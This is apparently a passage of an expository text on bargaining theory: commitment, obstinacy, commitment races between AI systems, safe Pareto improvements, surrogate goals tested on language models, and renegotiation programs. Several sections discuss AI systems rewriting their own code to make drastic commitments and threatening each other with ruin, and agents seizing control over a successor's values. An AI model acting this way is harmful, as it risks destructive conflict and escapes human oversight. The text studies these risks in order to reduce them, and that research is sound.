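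Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, gives a simplified version. After the sides make incompatible demands, each privately learns whether it is free or stuck. A free side can back down at no loss, while a stuck side would lose more by backing down than it could gain from peace. Each side is stuck with probability q. In one equilibrium, each side demands (1 + q)/2 of the gain from peace.

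Suppose q is 20%. Each side then demands 12 of the 20 units, so W asks to keep 17 units of territory and S offers it 13. If only one side is stuck, the other gives way. If both are free, both back down and they split the 20 units evenly. If both are stuck, which happens 4% of the time, they go to war.

Neither side gains by changing its plan. A free W that stands firm gets 12 if S is free and nothing if S is stuck, an average of 9.6. A free W that backs down gets 10 in the first case and 8 in the second, which also averages 9.6. W could have avoided any risk of war by asking for only the 8 units S was offering, but that is less than the 9.6 it gets on average.

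| Chance that each side is stuck | Each side demands (of 20) | Chance of war | Each side gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 20% | 12 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 15 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 19 | 81% | 1.9 |

In the last row, both sides are almost certain to be stuck, and they still make incompatible demands. S offers W only 1 unit, so W does better by demanding 19 and hoping S turns out to be free.

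When q is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of war. Suppose each side asks for 10 units, and both will be able to see who is stuck. If W asks for nearly 20 instead, it gains almost 10 when only W is stuck and loses 10 when both are. With q at 20%, only W is stuck 16% of the time, and both are stuck 4% of the time. When W is free, it can still take the 10 units that S offered. So both W and S should ask for more. If q is above one half, W is more likely to cause a war than to win by asking for more, so an even split can be stable.

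In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen changed one part of Crawford's model, in which a side decides whether to stand firm after it hears the other's demand. In their version, whether an attempt to commit succeeds depends only on chance, not on the size of the demand. So a side that is going to make an incompatible demand might as well demand everything.

Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time. A side that succeeds alone takes all 20 units, and if neither succeeds, the two sides split the 20 evenly. The table shows each side's average gain, with W's listed first.

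| | S tries to commit | S doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| **W tries to commit** | 7.5, 7.5 | 15, 5 |
| **W doesn't try** | 5, 15 | 10, 10 |

Each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try and end up with 7.5 each instead of 10. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma for any chance of success above 0 and below 100%. At 100%, W would gain nothing by committing if S had also committed. When commitments are certain and making one slightly lowers a side's payoff, Ellingsen and Miettinen found three possible outcomes: either side takes everything, or both are likely to commit and fight.

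This result depends on when the sides can commit. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, incompatible commitments may be unavoidable if the sides can attempt to commit only before the talks and can't be sure the attempts will succeed. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments instead lapse at random, and a side whose commitment has lapsed can make another. The sides begin with incompatible demands and hold out until one commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the final terms are.

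The number of parties also matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that a wasteful equilibrium always exists if everyone has to agree, but that every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule. A majority can leave out a party that demands too much, but two sides at war can't do this because a settlement needs both of them.

### When a greedy demand makes the other side firmer

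If W demands nearly everything, S has little reason to give way, so it is unrealistic to assume that the size of a demand has no effect on its chance of success.

Dutta's 2011 paper shows that this can prevent an impasse. Suppose the loss from backing down can range from small to large, and after making their demands, both sides learn its size almost exactly. If they face the same loss, the side with the larger demand gives way, so each side prefers to make the smaller demand and they never reach an impasse. If they face separate losses, they also avoid an impasse as long as large losses are likely enough.

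Dutta thinks sides often do learn how large these losses are before they have to decide. In 2011, the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption law, and nobody knew which side the public would support. Huge numbers of people then backed Hazare, who could no longer retreat without losing their trust. Rallies and opinion polls made this plain to everyone, and the government, which had less to lose, backed down.

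In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) lets the talks continue for as many rounds as the sides need. A side that backs down suffers a loss that grows with how far it retreats. Suppose it loses one extra unit for every unit it concedes. S has demanded 10 of the 20 units and expects to get 6 if the talks go to another round. If W demands 11, S can give way, take the remaining 9 and lose 1 for retreating. That leaves it with 8, so it prefers giving way to waiting. If W demands 14, S would take the remaining 6 and lose 4 for retreating, which would leave it with 2, so it stands firm. S stands firm against any demand above 12.

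The sides can still waste time in this model by starting with extreme demands and softening them over several rounds. But Dutta shows that they agree at once if they know each other well enough to drop any plan that both would rather renegotiate. As the loss from retreating becomes very large, such bargainers can only divide the gains in one fixed proportion, which depends on how patient each side is and how much each would lose by retreating. So commitment can settle a dispute peacefully, but only if the sides can see where an excessive demand would lead and have time to try again. W and S may have neither advantage if each must commit before hearing from the other.

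### Waiting for an opponent that may be obstinate

A side can gain bargaining power without binding itself if its opponent thinks it might be too stubborn to give way. In 2000, Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modelled a dispute in which each side is probably rational but may be obstinate, meaning it will never lower its demand. A rational side can then pretend to be obstinate, and it becomes more convincing the longer it holds out.

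Suppose sides i and j have demanded shares that add up to more than 1, and each is waiting for the other to concede. If j concedes now, it gets 1 minus i's demand. If j waits a moment longer, it loses a little because any settlement comes later, and that loss is j's discount rate times (1 minus i's demand). But i may concede during that moment, and j would then get its own demand, which is better than conceding by the amount the two demands exceed 1.

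A rational j will keep waiting without being sure to wait only if the expected gain equals the loss. This determines how fast i has to concede:

rate at which i concedes = j's discount rate × (1 − i's demand) / (i's demand + j's demand − 1)

For example, suppose W demands 70% of the gain from peace, S demands 60%, and a settlement loses 10% of its value to each side for every month of delay. Together, the demands exceed the available gain by 30%. W concedes at a rate of 10% × 30% / 30%, or 10% a month, and S at a rate of 10% × 40% / 30%, or about 13% a month.

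W's slower rate of concession is a disadvantage, because the faster a rational opponent would concede, the sooner one that holds out looks obstinate. S would therefore convince W that it is obstinate sooner than W would convince S. If each is 5% likely to be obstinate at the start, S would have to hold out for about 22 months to make W certain, and W would have to hold out for 30 months to make S certain. But a rational W would give up once it was certain that S would never concede, so both must become certain at the same time. This can happen only if W sometimes concedes at the very beginning. With these numbers, it does so 53% of the time. When it doesn't, its refusal makes it look more obstinate, and both sides become certain after about 22 months.

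W is in the weaker position because it asked for more. The less W offers S, the less S loses by waiting, so W can concede more slowly and still keep S waiting. Impatience also weakens a side, because the other side then has to concede faster to keep it waiting. If delay hurt S twice as much, W would concede at 20% a month, and S would have to give way at the start instead of W.

Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace* applies the model to war. Leaders may be obstinate because they want revenge or see a piece of land as part of the nation's identity. The militarily weaker side often concedes at the outset. If it doesn't, both fight on, and the stronger side concedes at the faster rate. This follows from the same reasoning as the formula. Fighting hurts the weaker side more, so it will keep fighting only if the stronger side is more likely to give way soon.

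The model gives one possible explanation for why very weak sides fight. Ramos-Mercado finds that in about a quarter of wars, one side had at least ten times the other's military capacity. The weaker sides probably knew they were weaker, but fighting could still convince the stronger side that they would never give in. A losing side that wants a conditional surrender could therefore fight instead of binding itself, but it would have to suffer part of the war to become convincing, whereas a credible commitment could have won it terms beforehand.

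### Commitment in the laboratory

In a 2015 experiment, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested Abreu and Gul's theory by having people bargain with opponents that might never lower their demands. As predicted, people imitated the obstinate opponents. But they made aggressive demands more often, and held out longer before agreeing, than the theory predicts.

A more recent experiment, in Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), gave people commitments that couldn't fail. At the University of Jena, 288 students played 16 rounds of dividing 12 euros, each with a new partner. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they disagreed, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, neither could commit beforehand. In another, the responder could first commit to a minimum, and in a third, both could do so at the same time.

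A responder who cared only about money should have committed to demanding 10 euros, because a proposer would accept the remaining 2. No responder did. The average commitment was about 6.4 euros, and an even split was the most common. When both sides could commit, responders demanded even less. Proposers also committed, usually to an even split, although they could only lose by committing rather than waiting for the responder's move.

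In the late rounds, almost every pair reached an agreement when one or both players could commit, while players without commitments still rejected many offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think players wanted to reward restraint and give each other equal opportunities. The experiment made restraint easy because the players were dividing money and 6 euros each was an obvious fair split. They also had many rounds to learn what others would do. S and W have no such obvious split, because someone could argue for giving W 15 units, the middle of the bargaining range, or 10 units, which matches W's chance of winning.

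### Commitment races

In the economic models, the sides know what game they are playing and what the odds are. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that are still learning about each other and have to decide how much to learn before they commit. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, was mainly worried about AI systems that could rewrite their own code. The argument runs as follows:

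1. A consequentialist, in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, chooses actions only for their expected consequences. It ignores how its situation arose, even if someone created that situation to exploit it.
2. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating.
3. It will also give in to credible threats itself, unless it has enough to lose from a reputation for weakness.
4. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.
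5. Each has a reason to commit before it learns about the other's commitments, even if it would have chosen better after more thought.
6. Two agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible commitments, and neither can then withdraw.

"First" refers to the order in which agents learn things, and clock time matters only indirectly. Suppose S signs a binding order on Monday to leave W only 6 units, and W signs one on Friday to fight unless it keeps 24. If W hasn't heard about S's order by Friday, they fight, and S gains nothing from having signed four days earlier. But if a consequentialist S had predicted W's order before Monday, it would have accepted W's terms that day, so W would effectively have gone first despite signing later.

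This is why thinking about an opponent can seem harmful. If S works out what W will do, it may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate, like a driver who loses at Chicken by foreseeing that the other won't swerve. S may therefore prefer to bind itself before thinking about W. But the less S thinks, the more likely it is to choose a bad commitment. Kokotajlo notes that the agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each does better individually by committing early.

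Updateless choice doesn't remove the problem, because an updateless agent still has to decide how much to learn before it fixes its policy. *The Commitment Races problem* compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once.

Even agents that want to be fair can end up in a war this way. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts demanding more than Nash's solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. These solutions give different splits for the machines that were dividing the universe, one with linear utility and the other with utility equal to the square root of its share. Nash's solution gives the linear machine 66.7% of the universe, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8% and leaves 38.2% for the other. If the linear machine has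 committed to Nash's solution and the other to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to about 105% of the universe, and they destroy each other's share over the extra 5%.

Derek Parfit described another collision in 1984. Two people who can't deceive each other share an island. The first becomes a person who always carries out threats, and uses a bomb that could destroy the island to force the second to work. The second escapes by becoming a person who always ignores threats. Both had good reason to change, but the first forgets for a moment that the second now ignores threats, and demands a coconut, threatening to set off the bomb. The second refuses to hand it over, and they both die because neither can change back in time.

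An agent gains less by racing to commit when more of its opponents have already committed. Suppose a driver can commit to daring before learning anything about the other driver, and a share u of opponents have already done so. Committing gets the driver −9 against those opponents and 5 against the rest, an average of 5 − 14u. A driver who waits gets 1 by swerving for the committed opponents and 2.67 from ordinary Chicken with the rest. Committing is better as long as u is below about 19%. If drivers keep committing until it is no better than waiting, two committed drivers will crash in about 3.6% of games, and the average payoff will fall from 2.67 to about 2.35, so the option to commit leaves everyone worse off even though most drivers don't use it.

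Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might threaten each other with ruin even though people seldom do. An AI system could make a drastic commitment just by changing its code, could prove it to others more easily than a person could, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't bind herself to do it.

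### Refusing to reward whoever commits first

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. If an agent refuses greedy demands often enough that nobody gains by making them, it doesn't matter who committed first.

Kokotajlo agreed that an agent worth calling rational would probably handle these situations well. But such an agent isn't a consequentialist in the narrow sense, because it refuses an offer that is better than nothing. Developers might build AI systems around standard theories in which an agent makes the best response to whatever it faces. A system might also start with such habits and be caught in a race to commit before it could change them.

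A more basic objection is that the other side can use the same kind of policy in reverse. Suppose W thinks keeping 15 units is fair and S thinks 12 is. S could fight more often the further W's idea of fairness is from its own, which would give W a reason to change its idea. Each side's policy works only if the other responds to it.

Yudkowsky expected sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid a contest over who could stay one step ahead, and to refuse anyone who tried to start one. Critics asked why agents with different starting beliefs would all adopt this standard. An agent that expected most others to simulate it and give way would have a reason to be stubborn. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had described what a solution should look like but had not derived one. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless choice, doubted there was a clean solution and thought agents might simply try to win such contests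 as cleverly as they could.

The objection is serious for two sides that have never dealt with each other. A policy of refusing greedy demands discourages opponents who know about it before they commit, but in a commitment race they may have avoided finding out.

### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposed remedy is to give everyone time to reconsider. Suppose two drivers use a shared system that records when each commitment arrives. Each driver can withdraw a commitment for one minute, after which it becomes binding. After one second, Driver 1 commits to daring. A second later, Driver 2 does the same without having seen Driver 1's commitment.

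Without the delay, they would crash. Under these rules, each driver sends the system a sealed final decision before the minute is up. Only the driver who committed later can make its decision conditional on the other's. So driver 2 writes "withdraw if driver 1 doesn't", and driver 1 leaves its commitment in place. Driver 1 gets 5 and driver 2 gets 1. The system keeps the decisions sealed so that neither driver can start a second race by proving early that it won't withdraw.

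The delay also gives the agents time to notice that their commitments conflict, which may not be obvious when many agents commit at once. Another rule lets the first driver agree to withdraw if the second makes a better offer, so they can replace a hasty result with one they both prefer.

But driver 1 still gets 4 units more than driver 2 for being one second faster, so the rules limit the damage but leave drivers with a reason to commit first. Driver 2 may also refuse to withdraw, hoping that driver 1 will fear a crash. The scheme also requires agents to make all their important commitments through the system, and an AI that can bind itself by editing its own code can easily bypass it. Countries that distrust each other would need to agree on who runs the system before they could benefit from its rules.

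### Committing without looking

Kokotajlo suggested that an agent in a race could keep thinking about strategy in general but put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, develops a similar idea for artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that an ASI can think for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't simulate its opponent until it has chosen its own commitment. An opponent's early commitment can't influence an agent that hasn't looked at it.

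Both sides might still demand too much, so the post proposes penalties that increase with the size of the conflict. Suppose two sides are dividing a pie, and each commits to taking 51% and leaving 49%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another 0.5% from the other's share for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's losses make it penalize the other more, until both have 47%. This destroys 6% of the pie, three times the 2% by which the demands overlapped.

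The second penalty is meant to discourage gambling on a high demand. Without it, a side could demand 70% in case the other had asked for only 30%. If the other had asked for 51%, the side demanding 70% would still get 49%, the same as if it had demanded 51%.

Under these rules, the two machines that disagreed about fairness would destroy about 15% of the universe instead of all of it. The losses grow quickly as the demands overlap more, and if the overlap reaches a third of the total, the penalties destroy everything.

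The post's author soon found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give way to any opponent that had made an unbreakable demand without knowing about the exception. This would avoid a fight and seemingly not encourage such demands, because an opponent that didn't know about the exception can't have been trying to exploit it. But if agents generally reason this way, those that make unbreakable demands in ignorance will win, and the race to commit first will start again.

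A reader replied that an agent can still discourage such demands by refusing them, because others may guess how it is likely to reason even if they can't simulate it. The author thought this might be right but became less confident that the races would end fairly. The author also worried that an intelligent agent might accidentally predict its opponent while thinking about what kinds of opponents exist. The post's graduated penalties don't depend on solving this problem and would still reduce the damage when two commitments overlapped slightly.

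### Committing to part of a plan

All of these proposals treat a commitment as a complete choice, but an agent can also bind itself a little at a time. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) allows for this. In its model, each agent eventually bargains through a program, as in a program game, but the agents needn't choose their programs at the same time. Until both know which program the other has chosen, each can commit to some restriction on its own program, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities.

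An agent might commit only partially, for example by refusing to accept less than half while leaving everything else open. It could also hand its later decisions to a successor that developers have trained to follow a particular decision theory, or adopt a public rule of treating both sides impartially. These measures give it some protection from early threats without forcing it to choose all its terms before it understands the situation.

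The two machines dividing the universe could both benefit from committing early only to refusing less than the minimum each gets under either idea of fairness. That minimum is 61.8% for the linear machine and 33.3% for the other. If both did this, neither could be forced to accept an extreme demand, and they would have about 5% of the universe left to bargain over. They could still fight if each later committed to taking all of that 5%, but they would have had more time to find a way of sharing it.

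Closing a channel can protect an agent that isn't ready to commit. Suppose W wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will. In the meantime, S may commit to a high demand, expecting W to learn of it and accept. If W visibly prevents itself from learning of S's commitments, S has less reason to make one. Visibly refusing to look helped players in Poulsen and Roos's experiment in much the same way. But DiGiovanni warns that this tactic is risky because S may close its own channel for the same reason. The two agents can then easily commit to incompatible terms.

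DiGiovanni also drops the assumption that agents will reach an equilibrium. In Crawford's model, W chooses its demand knowing how S is likely to behave. Agents in a commitment race may be badly wrong about each other, so their commitments can collide more often than they would in equilibrium. Dropping the assumption affects Ellingsen and Miettinen's result less, because in their model each side should try to commit regardless of what it expects the other to do.

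The model leaves out reputation, private information, commitments that others only partly believe, and the choices of AI developers, who might train their systems to cooperate. DiGiovanni doesn't expect private information or partly believed commitments to change which remedies look most promising. These include safe Pareto improvements, which change how the agents settle a dispute without leaving either worse off, even if their demands turn out to be incompatible.

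## Settling a dispute by its predicted outcome

If two sides can predict how their war would probably end, they can give each other the same chances of winning without fighting. In the territory example, they could hold a lottery with the war's odds, giving all 100 units to S with probability 0.9 and to W with probability 0.1. S then expects 90 units instead of 75, and W expects 10 instead of 5. Each side gains the amount it would have lost by fighting, and neither has conceded anything about who would win.

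A surrender requires S and W to agree on one of the many divisions that leave W between 5 and 25 units, and they want different ones. With the lottery, they don't have to choose. The lottery can also help when no division is acceptable to both. If W needs at least 30 units to survive, S will never concede enough. Compared with a war, the lottery gives W the same 10% chance and leaves S 15 units better off on average.

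So far, both sides have agreed on the odds. Suppose W thinks it would win 40% of the time, while S still thinks W would win 10% of the time. W expects 35 units from war and S would let it keep at most 25, so no division satisfies both. W would also reject a lottery that gave it a 10% chance. But they could agree to simulate the war and honour the result. If each thinks the simulation would go the way the real war would, W expects 40 units from it instead of 35, and S expects 90 instead of 75. These expectations add up to 130 units, so at least one side is wrong, but both prefer the simulation to war.

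### Safe Pareto improvements

The simulated war is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how a game is played that leaves no one worse off, however the original game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and each can raise an army or send only its leader. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both raise armies whatever else they do. That leaves this game:

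| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | -3, -3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts and doesn't know what the commission will do. The parliaments can still improve on this arrangement by telling the commissions to send only leaders and to treat a clash between two leaders as being as bad as war. The commissions then face the same payoffs as in the table, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, two leaders turn up instead of two armies, and each country actually gets 1 instead of -3. The other three results are unchanged. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the matching one, because otherwise a country that kept its army could invade its unarmed neighbour and get 5.

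In general, let Π(G) be the outcome that the representatives would reach in a game G. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if every player is certain to get at least as high a payoff from Π(G′) as from Π(G). Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that the representatives play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. With these assumptions, nobody has to estimate how likely any outcome is to show that G′ is a safe Pareto improvement.

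This is why players who disagree about how the game would go can still accept the change. Suppose Aliceland is sure that Bobbesia would back down, and Bobbesia is sure that Aliceland would. Neither will agree to toss a coin for the desert, because each expects 2 from the original game and only 1 from the coin. Under the new instructions, each still expects 2, and they avoid a war if both are wrong.

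This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the commissions will make the same choices. A commission that knew a clash was harmless, and cared only about the real result, would demand the desert more readily, so the instruction has to change what the commission is trying to achieve.

### Surrogate goals

An agent can use the same trick against threats. It adopts a surrogate goal, one it didn't originally have, so that opponents will threaten that goal instead of something it cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term the next year in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which compares the surrogate goal to a honeypot.

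*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells the AI agent that makes these decisions for him to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it would mind the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

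Suppose W can do 15 units of extra damage to S at a loss of 5 to itself. S could protect itself by having its negotiator treat the destruction of 5 units' worth of W's own gold as a loss of 15 units to S. W can then threaten to burn its gold instead, and it keeps its bargaining power because the negotiator gives way to this threat as often as it would have to the original one. If the threat fails, W burns its gold and S is spared the extra damage.

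W has no reason to prefer the new threat if carrying out either one would hurt W equally. S could make the new threat slightly less harmful for W to carry out, say a loss of 4.9 units instead of 5. But *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) finds that this weakens the target's bargaining position, so the reduction should be small. It is also hard to choose, because the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is (Baumann, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*). W also has to believe that S's negotiator really cares about the gold.

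Getting an AI agent to adopt a surrogate goal is itself difficult. Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They wanted the models to give in to both equally often. Only explaining the surrogate goal to a model worked badly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) did much better, and so did a method with three separate prompts. The first has the model check whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, the second has it rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and the third asks how it would respond to the rewritten version. The model makes its decision without seeing the original threat, whose harmlessness might have made it more willing to refuse.

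The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects, since the model responds as usual to anything that isn't a threat to burn money. But the models could only give in or refuse. A negotiator that can also make counteroffers or call the police would need its response translated back.

### Programs that renegotiate

In a program game, players submit programs that can read each other, so they can build the improvement into the programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants must choose when the two will meet. They meet only if both assistants choose the same slot, and otherwise both people get 0. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to person 1 and 1 to person 2. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

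Person 1 may submit a program that always chooses slot 1, expecting person 2's program to read it and give way. Person 2 may submit one that always chooses slot 2 for the same reason. The two people then don't meet, even though each program can read the other perfectly.

A renegotiation program has two parts. One is a default program, such as "always choose slot 1". The other is a replacement rule, which exchanges some outcomes for others that are at least as good for both players, such as "if we would choose different slots, use slot 3". The program runs like this:

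1. Read the other program and check whether it renegotiates too.
2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other. Here they choose slots 1 and 2, and both people get 0.
3. Apply both players' replacement rules to that outcome and check whether the results match. Here both rules give slot 3.
4. If they match, play your part of the replacement. Both programs choose slot 3, and both people get 1.
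5. If they don't match, do what your default program would have done against the other default program.
6. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, run your default program against it.

The programs depart from their defaults only in step 4, and only for something at least as good for both players. Willingness to renegotiate could still look weak and invite harsher treatment, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume players are certain that an opponent that ends up not renegotiating with a program will treat it exactly as it would treat that program's default. Under this assumption, a player never expects to lose by adding a replacement rule, even if its beliefs about its opponent are badly wrong.

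But the players may choose different replacement rules, and then step 3 fails. Person 1 might want to replace a missed meeting with slot 1, and person 2 with slot 2, so the original dispute starts again. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

### A guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of the selection problem by letting each program list many acceptable replacements. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The players don't need to bargain over that rule, because they can change their lists to cancel any advantage it gives.

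Each player is therefore guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each person's lowest payoff among these is 1, so both are guaranteed at least 1.

To reach this minimum, person 1 adds to the list every outcome that gives person 2 exactly 1 and person 1 at least 1. Person 2 does the same with the roles exchanged. Slot 3 is then on both lists. Person 1 concedes nothing with these additions to the list, because person 2 could have got 1 just by agreeing to slot 1 and so has no reason to hold out for one of person 1's additions.

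Each person's list also has to depend on the other person's list. If person 1 always included slot 3, the shared rule might pick it even when person 2 would have accepted something better for person 1.

The guarantee also requires each player to be certain that adding these outcomes won't lead the opponent to remove others that the player would have liked. This is plausible for outcomes that give the opponent no more than full surrender would, but much less so for more generous ones. If person 1 also listed a lottery that gave person 2 a payoff of 2, person 2 might drop slot 1 to get the lottery. Person 1 therefore has a reason not to list it, and the guarantee stops at 1.

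Further rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. Suppose the programs must improve the outcome for both players in every round, and each player thinks the other will probably have conceded nearly everything by the last round. Each then does best by offering a tiny improvement each round and waiting. Their payoffs rise every round, but DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the total improvement over the guaranteed minimum can be arbitrarily small.

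In Chicken, if both default programs would dare, the guarantee gives each driver at least 1 instead of -9. In the territory example, it adds nothing, because each side's worst settlement in the bargaining range is worth the same to it as war (5 for W and 75 for S). So the guarantee protects agents from conflicts that are worse than giving in completely, but S and W would still have to choose the lottery, or some other replacement, for themselves.

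The replacement can still involve conflict. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two agents deciding what values to give a successor. One demands half the influence over those values, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their programs could agree that if these demands clash, both agents will try to seize control without using the device.

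### Token games

Surrogate goals work only if an opponent can verify what an agent wants, and renegotiation programs work only if the opponent can read the agent's code. Governments can't easily offer either kind of proof. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) suggests a method that needs only promises, as long as others can see afterwards if one was broken. Before the real game, the players play a token game. Each writes an action on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The papers have no effect in themselves, but the players have promised to take particular actions in the real game depending on what is written.

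Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which driver 2 can also concede:

| | Driver 2 dares | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 dares** | -9, -9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Driver 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so nobody would expect a concession in ordinary play. But conceding produces 8 units in total, and no other outcome produces more than 6. The drivers can use the extra units to improve the whole game. In their token game, every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5:

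| | Driver 2 writes "dare" | Driver 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 writes "dare"** | -2, -2 | 5, 3 |
| **Driver 1 writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If driver 1 writes "dare" and driver 2 writes "swerve", driver 2 really concedes and driver 1 pays 3 of the 8 units to driver 2, leaving them with 5 and 3. If driver 1 writes "swerve" and driver 2 writes "dare", driver 1 pays 5. If both write "swerve", driver 1 pays 4. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery worth -2 to each, in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

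The token game keeps some risk of a crash because the drivers would write "dare" more often if it were safe. The formula preserves every comparison between payoffs, so a driver who would have dared in the original game should write "dare" in the token game. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver still dares 1 time in 6, and each driver's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. If both are sure that the other will swerve, each expects 5 from either game. Both then dare, and each gets -2 in the token game instead of -9 in the original.

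### Payments, burned payoffs and outside bettors

Payments can help even when there is no spare action like conceding. Suppose driver 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while driver 2 swerves. The drivers can then play a token game in which driver 1's payoffs change from v to 0.8v + 1.2 and driver 2's stay the same. Driver 1 is better off in every outcome except the best one, where the payoff is still 6.

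In ordinary Chicken, payments between the drivers don't help, because every outcome except a crash already gives them 6 units in total and leaves nothing extra to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by adding an outside bettor. The drivers promise that they will both actually swerve, whatever they write, and then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff that the written actions would have produced. If both write "dare", each must end up with -9, so each pays the bettor 12 units that it would have lost in a crash. The bettor buys the right to these 24 units in advance.

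If the bettor expects the mixed equilibrium, this happens 1 time in 36 and the right is worth 2/3 of a unit. The drivers split that price, which raises each one's expected payoff from 2.67 to exactly 3, the same as if both always swerved. This is insurance in reverse, since the drivers receive a fixed sum and pay out after a disaster. They mustn't learn the price until they have played, because they could infer from it what the bettor expects them to do.

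The players can also promise to burn some of their own payoff. This can help because a token game has to keep the same pattern of payoffs as the original, and sometimes the only available outcome gives a player too much to fit that pattern. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in two-player games, if burning makes possible an improvement that token games alone can't provide, that improvement can benefit only one of the players.

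They generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine actions per player to see how often such improvements exist. In the table, a "single agreed outcome" is at least as good for both players as anything that could have happened by default.

| Method | Games with an improvement | Games where it can help only one player |
|---|---|---|
| Single agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% |
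| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% |
| New instructions to representatives | 6.4% | 0% |

Payments make improvements far more common, but in most of these games only one player can gain. The other has no reason to object and not much reason to take part. When both can gain from improvements but prefer different ones, payments also make it harder to choose between them. A player who accepts the opponent's favourite gets on average about 9% of the most it could have gained. When players give their representatives new instructions instead of using payments, the figure is 46%, though such disputes are then rare.

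Wars don't have random payoffs, so these percentages can't show how often countries or AI systems could use the methods. An outside bettor is more widely useful. If the bettor gives every possible outcome some chance of occurring, an improvement exists unless the players are already certain to get the highest total payoff the game allows.

### Would the sides demand more?

Making conflict less damaging may make the sides more willing to risk it. In the territory example, suppose both know that a lottery will replace the war whenever their talks fail. S then expects 90 units if talks fail, so it won't let W keep more than 10, which is also the least W will accept. The bargaining range, which ran from 5 to 25, shrinks to that single point. Nash's solution had given W 15 units, so W is 5 units worse off than it would be without the lottery.

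This is a serious problem for a conditional surrender, because W gets its terms by being able to hurt S, and the lottery removes the harm. W should therefore agree to the lottery only if S will bargain as hard as it would have with a real war in prospect, and no harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives two versions of this condition:

- **Participation independence:** S's demands are the same as they would be if W had refused to take part in the lottery.
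- **Foreknowledge independence:** S's demands are the same as they would be if S had known, before choosing them, that W would refuse.

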